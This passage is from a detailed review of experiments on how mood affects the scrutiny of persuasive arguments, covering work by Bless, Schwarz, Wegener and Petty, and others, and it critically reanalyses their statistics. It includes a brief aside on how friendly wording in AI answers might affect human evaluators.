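The instruction increased D in both groups, so the gap between them shrank by less than a third. If a bad mood had exactly the same effect as the instruction, sad participants would have gained little from being told to evaluate the arguments. With only about ten women in each group, both the reduction and the remaining gap may be due to chance. The instruction clearly helped happy participants, but the fees do not show that it removed the effect of mood.

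A further difficulty is that when happy participants had to evaluate the arguments, their attitudes began to depend on argument strength, but the thoughts they listed mostly did not. They listed the same share of favourable thoughts after strong and weak arguments, and their share of unfavourable thoughts differed by only 6 percentage points. For sad participants, the differences were 22 and 16 points. In their original 1990 article, Bless and colleagues describe the thoughts as following a pattern parallel to the attitudes, which fits the sad participants better than these happy ones.

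One possible reason is that the instruction led happy participants to judge the arguments quickly and then report that verdict as their opinion. This would raise D without much more thought about what the arguments implied for student fees. Happy people in the later film experiment also distinguished well between strong and weak arguments if they had already rated the arguments. This explanation would still count against a strong form of the capacity explanation, because happy people would have had at least enough capacity to form the verdict while the tape was running.

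Defenders of the capacity explanation can reply in two ways. First, the tape fixed the time for listening but not for answering. Schwarz and colleagues accept that participants told to evaluate the arguments may have thought for longer before giving their opinion, and nobody recorded how long they took. Second, the language-comprehension instruction directed the other participants towards features of the speech unrelated to its content. Attending to these features may have used up some capacity. If so, the instruction to evaluate the arguments freed capacity as well as giving participants a reason to think.

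### Two instructions with different results

Innes and Ahrens (1991) compared elated participants with participants in a neutral mood. They asked some to imagine that they had to lead a round-table discussion and introduce ideas on the issue. They asked others to read the message as if they would be presenting an appraisal of it to another group for a class discussion.

Elated participants who expected to lead the round table distinguished between strong and weak arguments, and their mood no longer made a difference. Those who expected to present an appraisal did not distinguish between them. Innes and Ahrens concluded that mood affects motivation rather than capacity, because changing the participants' purpose was enough to restore scrutiny.

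The result counts against the idea that a simple request for care is enough. Only the round-table instruction helped, even though writing an appraisal sounds closer to the task in the student-fee experiment than introducing ideas at a round table does. Schwarz and colleagues leave the reason open, and they note that participants may have spent more time reading when they expected to lead the discussion. This experiment therefore does not fully separate motivation from time either.

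Innes and Ahrens suggest that instructions encouraging creative and uncritical reactions suit a good mood, and may have very different results from instructions that do not. Introducing ideas is arguably the more creative of the two tasks and appraising a text the more critical, so happy people may have put more effort into the first. This fits the idea that happy people are selective about what they put effort into, but it is only one possible interpretation, because the two instructions also differed in other ways. For instance, someone leading a discussion may expect to face questions that someone summarising a text does not.

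An experimenter could better separate inability from unwillingness by varying only participants' reason to think, and then only their reading time. Schwarz and colleagues called for experiments that change people's capacity to think without also giving them a motive to do so. Such experiments would have to hide why participants were given extra time, for example by presenting a slower tape as a technical feature of the recording.

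### Knowing that an argument is weak without using it

All of these tests measured scrutiny through people's attitudes towards the proposal. In the student-fee experiment, participants also rated the quality of the arguments directly, from 1 (not strong at all) to 9 (very strong). The weak arguments averaged 3.5 and the strong ones 6.0, and mood had no detectable effect on these ratings. So happy participants who thought they were in a language study recognised that one set of arguments was much better than the other, but approved of higher fees about equally after both.

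A student can recognise a weak argument without working out what it implies for her own opinion of the fees, and happy participants apparently skipped that second step unless prompted. The direct question is closer to what people do when their task is to rate arguments.

Mood could still influence quality ratings. The differences between the moods were smaller than chance variation would typically produce, but the groups were small. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points and each group had ten women, the standard error of the mood interaction would be about 1.3 points. The 2.5-point difference could then have been a full point smaller among happy people without the experiment reliably detecting it.

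Two other findings make a large loss of ability less likely. In the second fee experiment, participants in both moods could still tell strong arguments from weak ones when asked, even if they had been solving arithmetic problems while the tape played. Worth and Mackie found in 1987 that happy participants rated the quality of arguments much as participants in a neutral mood did.

In *Mood and the Use of Scripts*, Bless, Clore and colleagues (1996) argue that these ratings are a problem for any account in which happy people fail to process the message. If happy participants had not noticed the quality of the arguments when they gave their opinions, it is hard to see how they could have reported it shortly afterwards. In several studies, happy people also remembered a message as well as others did. Bless and colleagues conclude that happy participants noticed how good the arguments were but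 did not use this information when forming their attitudes.

However, participants answered the quality question after giving their attitudes, so some may have judged the arguments from memory only when asked. Their answers would then show that they had taken in the content, but not that they had judged it while listening.

Happy people's accurate ratings of the arguments also do not rule out the capacity explanation. When arithmetic problems took up some of their capacity, sad participants rated the arguments accurately too, but the difference in quality did not affect their attitudes. A shortage of capacity can therefore produce the same combination found in happy people. The ratings do rule out a shortage so severe that happy people could not follow the message.

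### Doing two things at once

A more direct test is to give people a second task and measure their spare mental capacity. If pleasant thoughts fill a happy person's mind, she should do worse than others when she has to listen to something while working on another task.

Bless and colleagues used this approach in 1996 with a story instead of a persuasive message. Their tape, "Going out for dinner", drew on people's script for a restaurant visit. A script is general knowledge of how a familiar activity usually goes; in a restaurant, people sit down, order, eat and pay. It lets a listener follow a story with little effort, but someone who relies on it may later make mistakes called intrusion errors, such as "recognising" that the guest paid the bill when the story never mentioned a bill.

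In the first of three experiments, 82 students at the University of Illinois spent 12 minutes writing about a happy or a sad event, either before they heard the story or before a later recognition test. A filler task of the same length, comparing geometrical figures, kept the interval between story and test constant. The researchers varied the timing because happy people might be more willing to guess "yes" during the test. If the mood came before the story and had faded by the test, such guessing could not explain any difference.

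Happy participants made more intrusion errors than sad ones, with people in a neutral mood in between. This shows that happy participants relied more on the script, but not whether they lacked capacity. The second experiment therefore gave participants another task during the story, and happy participants did better on it than sad ones. In the third experiment, they did better only when the story contained little that was inconsistent with the script. This makes sense if the script saved them effort, because a script helps little with events it does not include.

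Bless and colleagues argue that these results are incompatible with a general loss of capacity in a good mood. They also reject a general loss of motivation, since unmotivated people should have done poorly on the additional task too. In their view, a good mood signals to people that their situation is benign and that they can trust what they already know, while a bad mood signals that something is wrong and directs their attention to the details at hand. Happy people may then save effort by relying on general knowledge and use it for something else.

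This challenges the rival explanation and also changes the safe-environment one. In the earlier version, happy people see little need for effort, whereas in the new one they make as much effort as anyone else but base their judgments on different material. The 1996 account fits the finding that happy people relied on a general impression of the arguments when they had one, and research in which stereotypes influenced happy people more than sad ones. It is harder to apply to the original fee experiments. Students had no obvious script in which fees should rise, so it is not clear what knowledge would have moved happy participants towards the proposal after both weak and strong arguments.

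Happy participants did better than sad ones on the second task. This contradicts the idea that happy thoughts take up more capacity than sad ones, which must be true if the capacity explanation is to account for the fee experiments. The result is weaker evidence about Mackie and Worth's comparison with people in a neutral mood. Sadness can also occupy the mind, as research on depressed moods and memory suggests, so happy people could outperform sad ones even if both had less capacity than usual. A dinner story also makes different demands from eight or nine arguments for a position that the listener opposes.

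### The capacity explanation since the 1990s

The capacity explanation was common in the 1980s and 1990s but has since "gone out of favor", according to *Affective Ingredients*, Gasper and Spencer's (2018) review of how feelings influence thinking. They cite the script experiments and several later studies which suggest that positive feelings may leave capacity unchanged or even increase it.

A more general argument is that happy and sad moods can each increase thinking in some circumstances and reduce it in others. If a good mood only used up mental capacity, it should make demanding tasks harder in all circumstances. Yet happy people often do well at creative problems, and they can think in complex ways when a situation is important enough.

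Other findings, however, suggest that a good mood can impair the ability to think. Pupillo, Phillips and Schnitzspahn summarise research in which people in a good mood did better at tasks that require flexibility, creativity or word fluency, but worse at tasks that test executive functions. These are the processes by which people control their thinking, such as suppressing a habitual response, updating the contents of memory, switching between tasks and planning. Checking whether each step in a chain of reasoning supports the next probably requires several of them. Gasper and Spencer themselves list studies in which happy moods made people worse at reasoning from premises to conclusions and at estimating correlations from graphs.

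These results suggest that "capacity" is too broad a term. A good mood may make it easier to come up with ideas but harder to keep several of them in order. If so, it would be wrong to say that happy people have either more or less capacity overall. Poor performance on a control task, like a small D, could also reflect either inability or unwillingness, because people may do badly when they do not try hard. Laboratory tasks usually come with instructions to perform well, which makes lack of effort a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

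Gasper and Spencer review research supporting Petty and Briñol's view that mood changes how much people think only when nothing else has already determined it. But they list Smith and Shaffer (1991) among the studies that do not support this view, so it is not settled that strong motivation prevents mood from affecting how closely people scrutinize arguments.

The evidence now weighs against reduced capacity as the main reason happy people scrutinise messages less. Happy participants responded to an instruction while a tape ran at a fixed speed, recognised weak arguments when asked, and had more attention to spare than sad participants while following a familiar kind of story. Capacity may still have a smaller effect, with people in a good mood needing somewhat longer to get the same amount out of a dense message. The best evidence for this effect in persuasion is the longer reading times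 in Mackie and Worth's experiments, and it would matter most to readers with limited time.

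## Experiments that change what the pleasant feeling seems to be about

An experimenter can also test the explanations for reduced scrutiny by changing what people believe caused their mood.

Feelings-as-information theory makes the distinctive prediction that a good mood should stop reducing scrutiny once people trace it to an irrelevant cause. Someone who realises that sunshine has made her cheerful can't learn anything about a speech from her mood, so she should scrutinise the speech as closely as anyone else, even though she is still cheerful.

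The rival explanations do not obviously predict that a good mood will have a weaker effect when people attribute it to the weather. If pleasant thoughts take up room in a person's mind, they do so whatever she believes caused them. If she wants to stay happy, a mood caused by sunshine is as worth protecting as any other. Schwarz and colleagues add that mood-congruent memory should not depend on the perceived cause of a mood either. However, the test works only if the good mood lasts. If talking about the weather made people less cheerful, every explanation would predict a weaker effect.

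### A strange room and a rainy spring

Schwarz and Clore introduced this test in 1983 with two experiments on judgments of life satisfaction rather than persuasion. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they look back on how they set up the experiments.

The first experiment took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room at the University of Illinois that an earlier researcher had designed for hearing experiments with monkeys. Students believed they were taking part in a study of memory for sounds. They memorised short piano sequences and, while waiting for the memory test, described a happy or a sad event from their lives in great detail. The experimenters had told some students that earlier participants felt tense and depressed in the room, and others that earlier participants felt elated. They told a control group nothing about the room's effects.

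If students use their feelings as information about their lives, a sad student who thinks the room depresses people can blame the room and disregard her mood. If she thinks the room elates people, her sadness should seem like stronger evidence that her life is going badly, and she should rate her life even lower. If students instead judge their lives by the events that come to mind, what they were told about the room should matter much less, because all of them had just recalled a happy or a sad event. The sad students' ratings followed the feelings-as-information prediction. The happy students' ratings did not depend on what they had heard about the room.

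In the second experiment, the telephone survey mentioned earlier, an interviewer called students either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or on rainy days after the bad weather had returned. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and asked some students, as an aside, how the weather was. Others were told that the study was about how weather affects mood, and the rest heard nothing about the weather. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Mentioning it raised satisfaction on rainy days and again made no clear difference on sunny ones. According to Schwarz and colleagues, students' current mood was also correlated with their life satisfaction only when the interviewer had not mentioned the weather.

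In both experiments, the attribution affected only people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore argue that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so they look for an explanation only when they feel bad. This makes it hard to apply the results to happy readers, who may keep trusting their mood even when its real cause is easy to see.

The weather study also compared only a few days, and anything else that differed between them could have affected how satisfied students were. In 2017, Yap and colleagues published attempts to repeat such mood effects. Even if the original results hold, they concern the use of mood to reach a judgment and do not show whether people who discount their mood also examine arguments more closely.

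### Adding strong and weak arguments

Sinclair, Mark and Clore (1994), in *Mood-Related Persuasion Depends on (Mis)Attributions*, applied the weather test to persuasion. They approached students on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather and gave them strong or weak arguments for requiring graduating students to take comprehensive exams. They also drew some students' attention to the weather as a source of their mood. Varying weather, attribution and argument strength together allowed them to test scrutiny.

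Soldat (2001) summarises the results in *Colors, Smiles, and Frowns*, a dissertation that builds on this work. When nobody had mentioned the weather, students showed the usual pattern, with argument strength making a difference in unpleasant weather but not in pleasant weather. When the researchers had drawn attention to the weather, students scrutinised the arguments whatever their mood.

The reminder restored scrutiny in happy students, as the safe-environment explanation predicts. A remark about the weather seems unlikely to have cleared their minds of pleasant thoughts or removed their wish to stay happy. Of the experiments described so far, this one most directly supports the idea that happy people scrutinise arguments less because of what they take their mood to mean.

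In 1983 the reminder had changed the judgments of people in a bad mood, whereas here it changed the scrutiny of people in a good mood. Both results can be right if students normally scrutinise a proposal like this one. Students who set a bad mood aside would then still have a reason to think, so the reminder would change little. Happy students would scrutinise the proposal more once they set their mood aside, because on this reading happiness had lowered their scrutiny below its usual level. Worth and Mackie also found less scrutiny among happy readers than among neutral ones.

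But the reminder about the weather may instead have made students more careful in general, whatever their mood. Sad students were already scrutinising the arguments, so the effect would show up mainly among happy ones. Researchers could use the strange room to separate the two explanations by telling happy participants, before they read a message, that the room tends to make people tense. If the reminder worked by changing what the mood seemed to be about, these participants should trust their good mood even more and scrutinise the message less, whereas a general warning effect would make them scrutinise it more.

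The researchers also could not assign students to pleasant or unpleasant weather, so those they met on pleasant days may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to mood, such as how much of a hurry they were in. This affects the comparison between pleasant and unpleasant days more than the comparison between students who did and did not get the reminder on the same kind of day.

### Noticing a feeling and then discounting it

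People can set a feeling aside only if they have noticed it. Albarracín and Kumkale (2003) built a two-stage account on this idea in *Affect as Information in Persuasion*. People must first identify their feeling as something they could base an opinion on, and may then decide that it is irrelevant and discount it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how feelings enter into judgments and decisions, also describes discounting as the second of two stages.

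Both stages take some thought, and they have opposite effects. If n is the probability that a person notices her feeling and d the probability that she then discounts it, the influence of the feeling on her opinion is proportional to

n × (1 − d)

Mood should influence readers most when they think a moderate amount, because it affects their judgment only if they notice it and don't discount it. In an invented example, a distracted and indifferent reader notices her mood with a probability of 0.1 and never discounts it, so the probability that it influences her is 0.1. A moderately attentive reader might notice it with a probability of 0.8 and discount it with a probability of 0.25, which gives 0.6. For a very careful reader, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the result falls back to about 0.1. Earlier accounts had assumed that people rely on irrelevant feelings most when they think least.

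Albarracín and Kumkale tested this with 162 psychology students. The students wrote a letter about an experience that had made them extremely happy or extremely angry, then drank cola or bitter tonic water to strengthen the mood. Next they read a newsletter with strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. To vary the students' ability to think about the arguments, the experimenters played quiet coffee-shop noise or a loud conversation. To vary their motivation to do so, the experimenters said the exams would apply either to the students themselves or only to future students. A second experiment, with 164 students, used arguments against the exams, which most students already opposed.

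The table shows the difference in agreement with the message between students in a good mood and students in a bad mood, in points on a scale from −5 to 5. Positive numbers mean that the students in a good mood agreed more.

| Ability and motivation to think | Arguments for the exams | Arguments against the exams |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Only ability high | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Only motivation high | 1.3 | 0.8 |
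| Both low | −0.7 | −0.3 |

In both experiments, a good mood increased agreement when students had only the ability or only the motivation to think, but not when they had both or neither. The overall pattern was clearly significant in the first experiment and marginally significant in the second (p = 0.06). In a further experiment with 80 people and three levels of distraction, a good mood raised agreement by 0.9 points at the middle level and lowered it by 0.1 points at both the lowest and highest levels.

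According to the theory, discounting a mood completely should eliminate its effect, but students with high ability and high motivation agreed significantly less with the case for exams when they were in a good mood. They may have overcorrected, subtracting more than their mood had added. The reversal was smaller and not significant in the second experiment.

There was a general rise in agreement in these experiments, and students in a good mood showed no sign of scrutinising the arguments less. In the first experiment, strong arguments produced 1.2 to 1.4 points more agreement than weak ones unless ability and motivation were both low, and argument strength mattered about equally in the two moods. But the bad mood was anger, which Albarracín and Kumkale chose because earlier research had found that it affects processing much as happiness does. Bohner and colleagues' fluoride experiment suggested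 otherwise, since argument quality influenced angry people most and happy people least. Albarracín and Kumkale had no neutral group, so both moods may have changed how closely their students read.

Even so, the results show that readers can become more likely to agree in general without getting worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Which of these errors to expect depends partly on how much thought a reader gives the message, and someone who reads attentively but quickly may be especially prone to agreeing more in general.

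### Pleasant cues that do not change mood

In all these experiments, people's mood came from something outside the message. Other researchers have asked whether a pleasant signal accompanying the message can reduce scrutiny even if it doesn't change the reader's mood. Schwarz's extension of the theory to smiling faces allows for this possibility.

Soldat describes a 1997 experiment in which Ottati, Terkildsen and Hubbard showed viewers a videotape of a person making a series of statements with a happy, neutral or angry expression. Viewers could judge the person quickly by using the statements to fit him or her to a stereotype, or consider each statement on its own. Viewers with little motivation considered the statements individually when the face was neutral and relied on the stereotype when it was happy. An angry face had an intermediate effect. Highly motivated viewers considered each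 statement regardless of the expression. The expressions did not change how viewers felt.

Because the experiment included a neutral face, it shows that the smile reduced careful processing below its ordinary level, which a comparison of happy and angry faces alone could not have shown. The experiment did not compare strong with weak arguments, though, so it does not provide a value of D.

Soldat's three experiments all used arguments for comprehensive exams and a nine-point attitude scale. They grew out of earlier work with his supervisor, Robert Sinclair, and Melvin Mark, in which students solved difficult problems more accurately on blue paper than on red or white paper. Paper colour had no effect on the students' mood. In a pilot study for Soldat's dissertation, 64 people rated the feeling that the paper conveyed on a seven-point scale. Red averaged 5.05 and blue 4.31, so red seemed pleasant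 and blue close to neutral.

In the first persuasion experiment, students read the arguments on red or blue paper and believed that the colours helped the researchers sort their data. In the second, each student read the arguments aloud as a speech to a listener who worked for the experimenter and either smiled or looked serious. In the third, the arguments appeared on a computer screen, and a photograph of a smiling or serious face flashed between them for 13 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it.

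| Experiment | Cue | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper (87 students) | Blue | 6.32 | 4.02 | 2.30 |
| | Red | 6.26 | 5.42 | 0.84 |
| Listener (60 students) | Serious | 6.42 | 4.95 | 1.47 |
| | Smiling | 6.13 | 5.71 | 0.42 |
| Hidden photographs (55 students) | Serious | 6.63 | 5.08 | 1.55 |
| | Smiling | 5.97 | 4.93 | 1.04 |

D was smaller with the pleasant cue every time. Soldat concludes that such cues reduce scrutiny directly, without changing mood. He measured mood in the first two experiments and found almost no difference. In the first, students averaged 3.24 on a five-point mood scale with red paper and 3.31 with blue. The sample was large enough that red paper is unlikely to have raised mood by more than about a fifth of a point.

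Soldat's statistical tests support the conclusion less well than he suggests. The main test added D for the pleasant cue to twice D for the serious one. This sum is large whenever people distinguish between strong and weak arguments, even if they do so equally well with both cues. He also reports that D was significant with the serious cue and not with the pleasant one, but this does not show that the two values differ.

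His reported results allow a direct comparison. The gap in D between the two cues was 1.46 points for the paper (standard error about 0.73), right at the usual threshold of significance. It was 1.05 points for the listener (standard error 0.94) and 0.51 for the hidden photographs (standard error 0.96), so chance could easily have produced either gap. An average weighted towards the more precise experiments is about 1.1 points (standard error 0.5). Together, the three experiments favour a real effect but leave its size very uncertain.

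The evidence on how the cues worked is even weaker. In the photograph experiment, argument strength affected the thoughts students listed more after serious faces than after smiling ones, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. Students who saw serious faces recalled more arguments than those who saw smiling ones (3.86 against 3.11). Soldat reports this difference as significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test.

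None of the three experiments included a neutral cue, so either cue could have caused the difference. The pilot ratings suggest that red paper was the cue that differed from normal. But in the earlier problem-solving work, students did better on blue paper than on white, as if blue had made them more careful. The capacity explanation is implausible in either case, because red paper is unlikely to fill anyone's mind with pleasant thoughts, and a photograph that people cannot consciously see is even less likely to.

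Soldat did not test whether the cues lose their effect once people know about them. He expected that they would, as moods did in the weather experiment. Such a test would show whether people use an outside cue as evidence, as the theory describes, or respond to it more automatically.

### Sources that fit the reader's mood

René Ziegler's work suggests that the effect of a pleasant speaker depends on the mood people are already in. He starts from the finding that people in a good mood expect good things and people in a bad mood expect bad ones. When the first thing they learn about a speaker contradicts this expectation, they are surprised and examine the message more closely, whereas they see less need to when it fits. Happy people should therefore scrutinise an unpleasant speaker's message more closely, and sad people a pleasant speaker's.

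In *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, Ziegler and Diehl describe two experiments that Ziegler published in 2010. Happy participants distinguished between strong and weak arguments if the speaker was dishonest or dislikable, but not if he was honest or likable. Sad participants distinguished between them only if the speaker was honest or likable. Participants also reported more surprise when the speaker's likability did not match their mood.

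Ziegler and Diehl then varied both whether the speaker seemed honest and whether most people agreed with him. In Tübingen, 137 university students spent eight minutes writing about a happy or a sad event. They then read about a city employee who supported building a tunnel under Antwerp harbour. In one version he had once reported that his bonus was too large, and in the other he had refused to pay back the extra money. The students also read that either 67% or 34% of the city's residents agreed with him. His strong arguments included a 70% reduction in noise for people living near the existing road, and his weak ones a 2% reduction in exhaust fumes.

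The table shows D on a seven-point scale, calculated from the average attitude in each group.

| Speaker | Happy students | Sad students |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, majority position | −0.54 | 1.34 |
| Dishonest, majority position | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Honest, minority position | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Dishonest, minority position | 1.48 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Averaged over the four speakers, happy and sad students distinguished between strong and weak arguments equally well, so the clear mood interaction from the student-fee experiments was absent. Happy students scrutinised the arguments most when the speaker was dishonest and held an unpopular opinion, and least when the speaker was honest and held a popular one. Sad students did roughly the reverse. Ziegler and Diehl argue that this contradicts the claim that a bad mood leads to careful processing whoever is speaking.

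Each D in the table compares two groups of only eight or nine students, so the individual values are unreliable. The patterns for honesty and for majority support were significant, but not by a wide margin (p < 0.04 and p < 0.03), and the corresponding patterns in the students' thoughts fell just short of significance. The results also conflict with an experiment by Sinclair and colleagues from 2000, which Soldat cites. In that experiment, happy people did scrutinise a message from a likable source.

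This design also allowed a strong test of whether happy people rely more on cues. Someone using simple rules of thumb has two reasons to agree with a speaker who is both honest and in the majority, and two reasons to disagree with one who is neither. Averaged over strong and weak arguments, happy students agreed with the first speaker 0.56 points more than with the second, and sad students agreed with him 0.29 points more. This is the direction the two-route models suggest, but neither the effect of honesty nor that of majority support differed significantly between moods.

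Ziegler and Diehl write that persuasion research lacks evidence that happy people rely on such cues more than sad people do. They mention Mackie and Worth's result for expert sources as an exception, though it compared happy people with people in a neutral mood. Their conclusion fits the donation experiment described earlier, in which happy people responded to neither the purpose of the gift nor the list of donors.

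In an ordinary mood, how closely people scrutinise an argument seems to depend on the speaker's combination of qualities. Ziegler and Diehl report earlier work in which people scrutinised the arguments of likable non-experts and dislikable experts, but not those of likable experts or dislikable non-experts. Perhaps nothing about the likable expert struck them as odd, so they saw little reason to look closer.

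*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* reports an experiment in which a group that seemed either warm but less competent or competent but less warm promoted a shower foam. The warm group's product received better ratings overall (5.59 against 5.11). Argument strength made a much larger difference, with aspects of the product averaging 6.51 when the group promoted them with strong arguments and 4.24 when it used weak ones. The effect of argument strength agrees with Ziegler and Diehl's earlier finding that people scrutinise sources that combine a good quality with a bad one, as both groups did. The experiment also shows that warmth can improve ratings even among people who distinguish well between strong and weak arguments.

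### How far a smile resembles a friendly sentence

Of these designs, Ottati and colleagues' videotapes come closest to a friendly written tone. The speaker gave the pleasant signal while making the statements that viewers had to judge, and the signal affected viewers without changing their mood. Soldat's experiment with a smiling listener has the advantage of measuring D, but the smile came from the audience. A student who sees her listener smile may conclude that the listener likes her arguments, which gives her a reason to think better of them.

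A smile also differs from friendly wording in ways that could change the result. People can take in a face at a glance and separate it from what the speaker is saying, but friendly wording is part of the text and often contains claims of its own. If an answer praises the reader's question or agrees with her opinion, she may prefer it for that reason, however closely she examines the rest. The viewers of the videotapes were also forming an impression of a person, and a smile is relevant to that impression. The smile made no difference to highly motivated viewers, so it might have little effect on an evaluator who takes her task seriously.

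The attribution test is also harder to apply to friendly wording. The weather has nothing to do with comprehensive exams, so a student who notices its effect on her mood has a clear reason to set that mood aside. But friendly wording is part of the answer, and a reader who traces her good feeling to it may reasonably count it in the answer's favour. To discount the feeling when judging the argument, she would have to recognise that the wording has no bearing on whether the reasoning is sound. Reminding her of this before she starts reading would serve the same purpose as the weather question. If feelings-as-information theory is right, the reminder should increase D more for warm answers than for plain ones.

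## Experiments in which happy participants scrutinised as much or more

Most of the messages in the experiments described so far were unwelcome, such as arguments that students should pay higher fees or sit an extra exam. People who want to stay happy have a reason to give such messages little thought, whatever they take their mood to mean. If that explains the early results, happy people should scrutinise a pleasant message at least as closely as anyone else.

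### From mood maintenance to hedonic contingency

Alice Isen's idea of mood maintenance grew out of research on helping, gambling and decision-making. *Mood and Information Processing* (Handley and Lassiter, 2002) summarises some of this research. In 1978, Isen and Simmonds found that happy people were more helpful than people in a neutral mood when helping involved uplifting material, and less helpful when the material was likely to lower their mood. In 1983, Isen and Patrick found that happy participants took more risks than others on hypothetical bets and fewer on real ones. They suggested that happy people had more to lose from a real bet, because losing would also end their good mood.

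Isen did not think that happy people avoid effort in general. In other experiments, happy participants persisted longer than others at an interesting task, but at a boring one only if they knew it had to be done. Happy medical students worked out sooner than other students which of six patients was most likely to have lung cancer. Isen proposed that happy people check whether their situation is safe enough to pursue enjoyment or whether they need to guard against harm.

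Wegener and Petty (1994), in *Mood Management Across Affective States: The Hedonic Contingency Hypothesis*, developed this into a more specific theory and supported it with three experiments on how people choose activities. The hedonic contingency is the link between what people do and how good or bad they feel afterwards. Wegener and Petty argued that happy people have more reason than sad people to choose carefully. Few activities leave a very happy person as happy as she was, so she learns to consider how each one will affect her mood. A sad person has less need to do this, because almost anything she does will make her feel better. Earlier theorists had expected sad people to manage their moods more than happy people do, because sad people have a mood to repair.

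An invented example illustrates the size of this incentive. Suppose ten activities would leave a person at mood levels 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Eight of them would improve the mood of someone at 2.5, but only two would improve the mood of someone at 8.5. If both pick at random, the sad person gains 80% of the time and the happy person 20%. If they check first, both can gain every time. Checking therefore raises the happy person's chance of gaining by 80 percentage points and the sad person's by only 20.

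For persuasion, the hypothesis implies that happy people's D, the argument-quality effect, should be larger for pleasant messages than for unpleasant ones, while sad people's D should be about the same for both. Happy people should distinguish between strong and weak arguments less than sad people do when the message is unpleasant, as they did in the student-fee experiments, but as well or better when it is pleasant. The early experiments could not test this because they never varied how pleasant the message was.

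### One tuition plan, presented as good or bad news

In 1995, Wegener, Petty and Smith published two experiments that tested these predictions. The first compared happy participants with participants in a neutral mood. When the message did not threaten their mood, happy participants scrutinised it more closely than neutral ones did. Because the comparison group was in a neutral mood, this result means that happiness raised scrutiny above its ordinary level.

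The second experiment compared happy and sad participants, who read about a plan for students to work part-time for their university. In the uplifting version, students could choose to work in return for lower tuition fees. In the depressing version, all students had to work or pay out-of-state tuition fees. The strong and weak arguments for the plan were the same in both versions. Happy participants scrutinised the uplifting version more than sad participants did and the depressing version less. Sad participants distinguished between strong and weak arguments in both versions.

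The uplifting version was also the one students were inclined to agree with, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a pleasant message from the effect of one that readers tend to agree with. A warm AI answer can be pleasant, easy to agree with, or both. If its friendliness makes it pleasant to read, the hedonic contingency hypothesis predicts that a happy evaluator will read it more closely, the opposite of what the early experiments suggest. The same evaluator might skim an answer that tells her she is wrong.

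Schwarz and Clore replied in 1996 that the result might depend on the cover page, which had told participants that the essay would make them happy, or sad, if they thought about it carefully. They accepted that happy people will make an effort when they can see that it will keep them happy. But they argued that without such a forewarning, a good mood gives people no reason to think about a message, even a pleasant one. They also expected sad people to scrutinise a message regardless of how it might make them feel.

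### Repeating the experiment without the forewarning

Handley and Lassiter tested this reply with 346 students at Ohio University, using the essays from 1995. Half of the students got the original cover page and a title that announced good or bad news. The others got no cover page and a neutral title, "Students Learn of Tuition Plan". The experimenters induced mood with a magazine-style article about either a disaster in Cameroon or a reunion at a very friendly restaurant. Mood then averaged 3.4 on a 15-point scale after the disaster article and 13.0 after the reunion article, a much wider gap than in the student-fee experiments.

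The table shows D for attitudes, calculated from the group averages on a nine-point scale. The last two columns show the same difference for listed thoughts. Handley and Lassiter scored these by subtracting each student's number of negative thoughts from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total number of thoughts, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

| Mood | Forewarning | D, uplifting | D, depressing | Thoughts, uplifting | Thoughts, depressing |
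|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Yes | 2.09 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Happy | No | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.11 |
| Sad | Yes | 2.40 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Sad | No | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.65 | −0.07 |

Among happy students who were not forewarned, D was significantly larger for the uplifting version than for the depressing one, by 1.8 points. Schwarz and Clore had expected this difference to disappear without the cover page, so the result counts against their reply.

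The happy students who did get the cover page were in the same conditions as those in the 1995 experiment. The earlier result did not clearly recur in their attitudes, where the difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). It did recur in their thoughts, as the quality of the arguments strongly affected how favourable these were if the message was uplifting but had almost no effect if it was depressing.

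Sad students did not behave as either side had predicted. With the forewarning, they distinguished between strong and weak arguments in both versions, as in 1995, but without it they did so only in the uplifting version. For the depressing version, D was 1.93 with the forewarning and 0.34 without it. This difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is only just large enough to take seriously.

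Handley and Lassiter suggest that the forewarning made the bad news seem milder to sad students, because it did not sound much worse than how they already felt. Forewarned sad students did expect the depressing message to be slightly less unpleasant than happy students did (3.75 against 3.21 on a nine-point scale). This would also explain why sad people were so careful in the early experiments. Participants usually knew from the start that they would hear about higher fees or a new exam, which could have served as a forewarning. But almost any introduction to an unwelcome topic would count as a forewarning, so the early experiments are little evidence for or against the explanation.

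Comparing the two moods directly gives less support to every theory in this debate. Averaged over the four kinds of message, D was 1.6 points for both happy and sad students, so the mood interaction was about zero (standard error roughly 0.4). Even for the depressing version, which most resembled the student-fee messages, sad students' D was only about 0.2 points larger (standard error roughly 0.5). An interaction of 2.5 points, as in the first student-fee experiment, would have been easy to detect. Ziegler and Diehl cite this work and the 1995 experiments as exceptions to the usual finding that happy people put less effort into processing a message than sad people do.

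The contrast may be partly due to how students received the message. They read the essay from a folder, whereas participants in the student-fee experiments heard a tape once. Mackie and Worth had found that happy and neutral readers no longer differed when they could read for as long as they liked.

If the hypothesis is right, the content of the message should also matter more to happy people than to sad people. The gap in D between the uplifting and depressing versions averaged 1.3 points for happy students and 1.0 points for sad ones, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Handley and Lassiter report a highly significant result from a test tailored to their predicted pattern, but this test added up D across the five conditions in which they expected scrutiny. That sum would have been large even if students had scrutinised everything equally.

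Handley and Lassiter conclude that happy and sad people both adjust their effort to how pleasant a message is. But they had no neutral group, so they cannot show that mood affected this. Students in an ordinary mood might also have cared more about the arguments for a plan that would save them money than about the arguments for a plan they disliked.

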